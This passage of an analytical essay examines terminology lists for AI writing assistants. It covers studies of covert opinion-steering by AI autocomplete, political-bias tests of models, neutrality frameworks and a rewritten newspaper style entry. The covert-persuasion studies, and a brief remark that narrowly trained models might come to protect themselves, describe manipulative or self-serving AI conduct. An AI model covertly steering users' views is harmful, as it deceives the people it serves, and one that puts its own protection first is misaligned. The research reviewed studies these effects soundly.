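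Outsiders can easily detect a trained preference but can't easily explain it. A tester could ask a model a thousand times to describe a database and its copies, then count how often it writes "primary" and how often "master". If it nearly always writes "primary", the developer may have required this, the annotators may have preferred it, or the training data may have included many recent manuals. A critic could show that the preference exists, but wouldn't know who was responsible for it and would have no list entry to amend.

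### Whether people notice the influence

Experiments suggest that people usually don't notice when a tool is steering what they write, which makes publishing the list more important. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Before each request, the researchers' software secretly added an instruction to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. A vendor's private system prompt can work similarly.

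People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was strongest among the fastest writers. But the assistants also influenced people who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

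The assistant also seemed to change what people thought. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects on attitudes were small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

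*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants. In one experiment, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

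In another experiment, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. If this result holds for word lists, a notice such as "this assistant follows an inclusive language guide" would do little to protect users who read it. The better reason to publish the guide is that other people can then examine it and object.

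One possible explanation is that an assistant influences people by choosing what they think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but that the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it suggests why people might feel in full control of a text and still be influenced.

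All three experiments on attitudes measured opinions soon after a single writing task. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a longer and more realistic test with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

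Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political risk, because chatbots can't force people to have persuasive conversations.

The comparison doesn't show that hiding influence makes it weaker, because the two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about persuading the person. A difference caused by the amount of argument would fit what Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which is that AI systems persuade people better than experts do mainly by supplying more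 information, faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

### How far this applies to single words

None of these experiments tested a word list. The assistants supplied arguments, but replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" gives the reader no new argument and almost no information. If people are persuaded mostly by information, replacing one term should change their opinions much less than a paragraph of suggestions would.

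The closest evidence covers what people write but doesn't measure their beliefs. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write very short stories, most of them with a tool that suggested single words, as a phone keyboard does. The suggestions for each story either followed a stereotype, such as a male doctor, or went against it. The table gives the number of stories with a male character for every story with a female one.

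| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |

Suggesting a woman clearly increased the number of female characters, although male characters remained more common. Suggesting a man increased the number of male characters, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants rejected suggestions that went against the stereotype more often than those that followed it. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a tool would have to suggest a woman for 52% of detectives for the detective to be a woman in 26% of the stories, which is roughly women's share of real American detectives.

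Single-word suggestions can change a text considerably, but people who choose each word reject some of them. When a model writes a whole document from a word list, nobody rejects any of the words unless someone edits the result. However, "he" and "she", unlike "allowlist" and "whitelist", give the reader a fact about the character.

Readers may also react to a word without knowing there was an alternative, as the clinicians who read "substance abuser" did. That experiment is better evidence that a single term can influence a judgement than any of the experiments with writing assistants, though it doesn't show that the effect lasts.

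Writers also have a reason to want to see the list, even if it never changes anybody's mind, because it could distort how readers perceive their opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without help from an AI model, and the help distorted how readers perceived them and their views. The study tested help with whole paragraphs, but something similar could happen if an assistant changed "illegal alien" to "undocumented immigrant" in a letter to a politician. The politician could think the writer's opinion is more liberal than it is.

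### Whether publication makes a choice look settled

A published list can make a disputed choice look like an agreed one. A programmer who finds "person with a disability" in an official-looking guide may assume that experts or disabled people have settled the question. Other organisations may then copy the entry, which makes the agreement look wider than it is. A model that follows the guide uses the term in every document, usually without mentioning that anyone objects.

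Publishing a list also lets outsiders challenge the choices behind it. Public criticism led Stanford to withdraw its list, and critics could hardly have mocked the same entries in a private system prompt. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) offers some evidence that outside views can change a specification. It describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the text in response to the disagreements, though it still decided which changes to make.

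This reply is convincing when somebody is paying attention to the list. Stanford's site was public for about seven months before it attracted national criticism, and the list in a small software project may never attract any. But a private list's choices are just as settled for the people who have to use the product, and they are harder to find.

Authors can also reduce the problem by writing the disagreement into the entry, as OpenAI's standard would require. An entry on disability might read:

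> Replace "disabled person" with "person with a disability" in general documents. Our advisory committee preferred this wording because it puts the person first. Many disabled people prefer "disabled person" because they see disability as part of who they are. If you know what someone prefers, use that.

This version is several times as long as the bare substitution, and it still prescribes a model's wording. But it makes clear that the question isn't settled, and a disabled reader who objects can ask why the committee's preference should outweigh their own.

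## Alternatives to one fixed list

An organisation that doesn't want one list to settle every case can tell the model to be neutral in general, let other people choose the terms, or ask the public. Two requests show how these options differ. A newspaper reporter asks an assistant for "a short article about a plan to give driving licences to illegal immigrants". A librarian asks for "a paragraph for our website about services for disabled people". With a fixed list, the model might change "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants" and "disabled people" to "people with disabilities", no matter who asks or who reads the result.

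### A general instruction to be neutral

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, gives a general instruction to "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible", without specifying which terms are loaded. Operators can change this default within limits, just as they can turn off balanced answers in an app for debate practice.

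For the reporter's article, Claude could use a factual description such as "immigrants living in the country without legal permission". The library page is harder, because "disabled people" and "people with disabilities" both have opponents, so there may be no neutral term. Claude could stay consistent with "where possible" by describing the step-free entrance and the large-print books without naming the group, keeping the librarian's phrase, or using whichever phrase its training made more likely.

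Lawyers would call the list entry a rule and the general instruction a standard. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. Drivers can tell whether they are keeping to the limit, but it allows 50 in thick fog and forbids 55 on an empty road. The standard fits both situations better, but drivers can't be sure what speed a court will consider safe. Similarly, a find-and-replace entry for "illegal immigrants" gives predictable results even when they are wrong, but nobody can be sure which term a model will choose for the reporter's article if it is told only to be neutral.

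Courts make standards more predictable over time by publishing decisions that people and later judges can consult. A model's choices don't usually accumulate like this, and users can't look up which terms Claude judged neutral last month. An operator could imitate the courts by adding decisions on difficult cases to the prompt, but each addition would make the prompt more like a word list.

Askell and colleagues describe the same trade-off for models. They accept that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to manipulate, but they generally prefer judgement because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They would use rules where mistakes have very serious consequences, where judgement may be unreliable, or where people would exploit the lack of a firm commitment. A badly chosen word on a library website is easy to correct, so the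 consequences of mistakes are a weak reason for a word list. Unreliable judgement is a better reason, given how differently the models in earlier experiments understood neutrality.

They also worry about training a model on narrow rules without explaining them. In their example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. A model trained to swap words without knowing why might learn something similar. This concern applies less to a list in a prompt, which doesn't retrain the model.

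Broad principles can still be informative. The law professor Yuval Shany and co-authors, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, say that many parts of the constitution are principles and not clear-cut rules. But they also say it provides concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions, such as definitions, examples and ranked priorities. The constitution's sentence about terminology has no definition or example, so it is one of the harder parts to check.

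A written default can be a compromise between a rule and a standard. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which it has since revised, OpenAI wrote down default answers that developers and users could override. It argued that a model could in theory work out many answers from higher-level principles, but that doing so in every conversation was impractical and made the model less predictable. A newspaper could similarly specify a usual term and let its reporters replace it for a good reason.

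Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between ethical and philosophical positions. Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, they aim for value judgements that a wide range of people can be "reasonably comfortable with". They expect to revise the document. In late November 2026, the online version, *Claude's Constitution*, still described itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude's character.

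### What political-bias tests measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political bias, but neither test directly scores which of two rival terms a model uses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposite political sides, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

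Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also graded whether the model acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't fully equal, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts and the others had them.

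Claude's system prompt included an instruction to prefer neutral terms, but the test didn't score this separately. Suppose a model wrote two opinion pieces about driving licences, using "illegal aliens" in the one against the plan and "undocumented immigrants" in the one for it. If the arguments were equally good, the pair could score full marks, which seems fair because each side got its own vocabulary. But the score wouldn't predict which term the model would choose for the reporter's single news article.

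Graders also have to interpret "even-handed". An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on a sample of 250 prompts. The grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer merely said the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. In the main study, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement makes the measurement more consistent, but two models can share a mistaken idea of fairness.

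OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the strongly liberal version mentioned "racist border militarization" and the strongly conservative one mentioned a country "being invaded". A model graded the responses for five kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | How it might appear in an answer to the reporter |
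|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | Putting "illegal immigrants" in scare quotes |
| Escalating the user's language | Changing "illegal immigrants" to "invaders" |
| Expressing a personal opinion | "I think the licence plan is a good idea" |
| Covering one side | Giving only the arguments against the plan |
| Refusing without a good reason | Declining to write about immigration |

Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower scores meant less bias. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. Two of the five categories concern wording, but neither clearly covers an answer that changes "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants" without comment.

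Some newer tests come closer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed the contested terms in users' questions, but scored the opinions in the answers, not the terms the models used. Changing the terms had the smallest effect on questions about immigration, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.10 for the Israel-Palestine war. So the reporter's use of "illegal immigrants" may affect the article's content less than a loaded term would on some other subjects. The researchers had a language model suggest the rival terms and then reviewed them, so even this test depended on somebody's judgement about which words are politically loaded.

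*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had models grade the neutrality of whole encyclopedia articles. The prompt defined neutrality, because people understand it in different ways. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86.25% of the grades stayed the same, and only about 4% switched between positive and negative. This makes the test more trustworthy, but it also suggests that the models were mostly applying an idea of neutrality they already had. Adding a careful definition to an operator's prompt may therefore change little.

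The studies that counted partisan phrases and gender-neutral nouns show how to measure word choice itself. A tester could send the reporter's request in three versions, with "illegal immigrants", "undocumented immigrants" and "people without legal permission", and count the terms in the resulting articles. Running the test with and without the neutrality instruction would show whether the instruction made the model more consistent. For the library page, the tester could count how often each phrase appeared but couldn't score the results, because there is no agreed right answer.

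### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. Aiming for neutrality itself expresses values such as tolerance. A moderate view is still a political position, and taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to know. The technical obstacles include biased training data, and even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer in a particular case.

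Their argument about moderate views is weaker for words than for policies. People can use "without legal permission" to argue for or against the licence plan, but the phrase isn't a position halfway between the two. Their argument about inaction does apply well to the library page. If the assistant uses whichever phrase is more common, it favours the side that has already got more people to use its wording.

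Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge a possible exception. Some philosophers think a principle can be neutral in its justification, meaning that the reasons for it don't assume one way of life is better than another. A newspaper could justify a term by saying that readers of all political views will understand it, though this still assumes that a newspaper should serve all of them.

They conclude that developers should still try to approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to do this, and the table shows how these apply to the reporter's article.

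| Approach | What the assistant or its developer would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to write the article | The reporter gets no help |
| Avoidance | Write about "the licence plan" without saying who would benefit | Readers miss an important fact |
| Reasonable pluralism | Give both sides' terms | Somebody decides which terms are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Use one term and note that some people object to it | The term may still influence readers |
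| Uniform neutrality | Use the same term whoever is asking | Users can't have the term they prefer |
| Reflective neutrality | Use the term that fits the user's politics | It may reinforce the user's views |
| System transparency | Publish the model's biases, including its word list | Publication doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let assistants with different biases compete | Users may be confused by the differences |

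Fisher and colleagues tested several models on political opinion questions. GPT-4o gave more than one viewpoint in 99.3% of its replies, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about a fifth of its replies. These models are now old, and the labels are approximate, because GPT-4o assigned them and a small human check found only 75% agreement. GPT-4o also labeled each answer as a whole, so the results don't show which terms the models used.

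Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality with a short formula:

```
M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)
```

One alternative is to require a model to give about the same answer to the same request, whatever background information it has about the user, such as their politics or location. But a reporter who writes "illegal immigrants" and one who writes "undocumented immigrants" have sent different requests, so a model could meet this requirement and still copy each reporter's term.

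Models already give different answers to different users. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short description of the user before a survey question, the answers moved towards the user's stated politics. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made much less difference.

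### Letting someone else choose

A developer could offer operators several named lists, perhaps one from a news agency and one from a disability organisation. The newspaper and the library could each pick a list that suits their readers, and users could see from the name whose judgements it reflected. This works well when an organisation has a clear purpose and an audience that knows what to expect. But the developer would still decide which lists to offer and which one to apply by default.

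The operator might also hide its choice. If an operator asks Claude to keep its system prompt confidential, Askell and colleagues want Claude to withhold the contents but admit, if asked, that the prompt exists. The reporter could then learn that the assistant has hidden instructions, but not that they include a word list.

Developers and users can also disagree. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec put its own fixed rules first, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. If the library's supplier, which counts as a developer, requires "people with disabilities", its instruction outranks the librarian's. OpenAI defends following this chain of command by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom, though in this case the supplier gets more autonomy than the librarian. OpenAI accepts that some people will disagree with particular results.

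The lowest level in the 2025 document consisted of guidelines, which context alone could override. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If person-first wording were only a guideline, the librarian's use of "disabled people" might override it. The librarian might have chosen that phrase on principle or just typed the first one that came to mind.

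Using the user's own terms works best for private writing. If someone is drafting a letter to a politician, the model should probably keep their vocabulary so that the letter represents their view. This approach works badly for a reporter, whose article reaches readers on both sides. Two reporters at the same newspaper could also describe the same people differently in articles about the same plan, without an editor deciding that they should.

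A user's term can also contain an assumption that the model has to interpret. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes associated with particular cultures. The requests didn't name the target language but used politically charged terms such as "aggressor", "enemy", "neighbour" or "coloniser". Across 15,680 responses in 17 languages, the models settled on an interpretation rather than simply declining or asking what the user meant. Western models tended to give vague reasons for their choices, while Chinese models tended to give none. Changing the charged term changed what the models did. Telling a model to follow the user's terms could therefore lead it to accept the claims behind them.

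The people described could choose the words instead. This works for a profile of one library user, but the thousands of people covered by a page about services have no single preference to follow. Asking people what they prefer is harder still for the immigration article, because those without legal permission to stay may have good reason not to identify themselves to a newspaper.

Finally, the assistant can give both terms and say who uses them. The article could first mention "people whom supporters of the plan call undocumented immigrants and opponents call illegal immigrants". This is informative in an article about the terms themselves, but clumsy in one about driving licences. It may also be inaccurate, because some supporters say "illegal immigrants". The article still needs a term to use after the first sentence, and a headline has no room for both.

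The library could write "disabled people and people with disabilities" once, but some readers would wonder whether these were different groups. Giving both terms can also make a fringe term look respectable, which would be a particular problem if that term were a slur. Fisher and colleagues warn about this kind of false balance between opposing views.

### Asking the public

A developer could also ask a broad group of people to choose the principles or the terms. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two sets overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine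 social categories and did about as well at language and mathematics.

These results suggest that public input doesn't have to make a model worse, but the participants chose general principles rather than individual words. One principle was that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities. That would be a good reason for the library's assistant to write clearly, but it doesn't determine what the page should call disabled readers.

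The method also favoured proposals that appealed to people in different opinion groups. One way to measure this is to multiply together the percentage of each group that agrees with a proposal. For example, a survey could divide people into two equal groups, ask which terms they would accept in a news article, and multiply the two groups' acceptance rates for each term.

| Term | Group A | Group B | Average | Product |
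|---|---|---|---|---|
| "undocumented immigrants" | 95% | 35% | 65% | 0.33 |
| "people without legal permission" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first term wins on average support, while the second wins on the product. The product gives more weight to agreement between the groups, which suits a newspaper with readers in both. But choosing that formula is a value judgement that somebody has to make before counting the votes. If every term scores badly, the method may leave the question out, even though guidance matters most for disputed terms.

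In OpenAI's collective alignment survey, people ranked possible answers to the same prompts instead of proposing principles. A similar survey could show people several versions of the reporter's article that differ only in the term used. This would be more realistic than asking about the terms alone, because people may accept a phrase in a news report that they would reject in a speech.

Public input also depends on who counts as the public. A survey of American citizens about the immigration article would leave out the people the article describes. A representative survey about the library page would include disabled people, but the majority could still outvote them. Fisher and colleagues list majority bias among the weaknesses of democratic methods, along with the difficulty of running them at scale and keeping up with changing norms. A developer could give more votes to the people described,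 but it would have to decide how many.

### One entry rewritten

The newspaper could combine several of these approaches in one entry. The original entry is only an instruction to replace "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants". A fuller version, with an invented decision process and review date, might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Terms to avoid | "illegal immigrants", "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" |
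| Usual replacement | "people living in the country without legal permission", or something more exact where we know it, such as "people who have overstayed a visa" |
| Reason | "Illegal" seems to condemn the person, and "undocumented" seems to play down the breach of the law. We want readers to reach their own view |
| Evidence | In US law, "alien" covers people who are not immigrants, and people who overstay a visa may have plenty of documents. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that rival terms in questions about immigration moved AI models' answers by 0.28 points out of five. They did not test human readers |
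| Scope | News articles and explanatory pages. Keep the original words in quotations, laws and titles. In opinion pieces, the writer chooses. Leave legal status out where it is irrelevant |
| Dissent | Some readers think our phrase is too soft on lawbreaking. Others think that any emphasis on legal status is stigmatising. Many find it long |
| Decided by | The standards editor, after consulting staff and readers with different views on immigration |
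| Review date | 1 December 2027, or earlier if the law changes |

With this entry in its prompt, the assistant could begin the reporter's article with "a plan to give driving licences to people living in the country without legal permission" and then write "they" or "these drivers". The entry makes the model's wording more predictable than a general instruction would, because it gives the usual wording and the exceptions. The wording is still less predictable than with the original entry, because the model has to decide whether legal status is relevant and whether a phrase is part of a title. The model could also get the facts wrong, for example by applying the phrase to asylum seekers who have permission to stay while they wait for a decision.

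The newspaper still makes several value judgments. It assumes that a news article should not take sides, and that avoiding the appearance of taking sides is worth a longer sentence. It treats objections from both sides as worth recording, however many people hold them. The replacement also describes people by their legal immigration status, which someone who thinks the country's immigration law is unjust may not accept as a neutral starting point. The standards editor has the final say, rather than the reporter or the people in the article.
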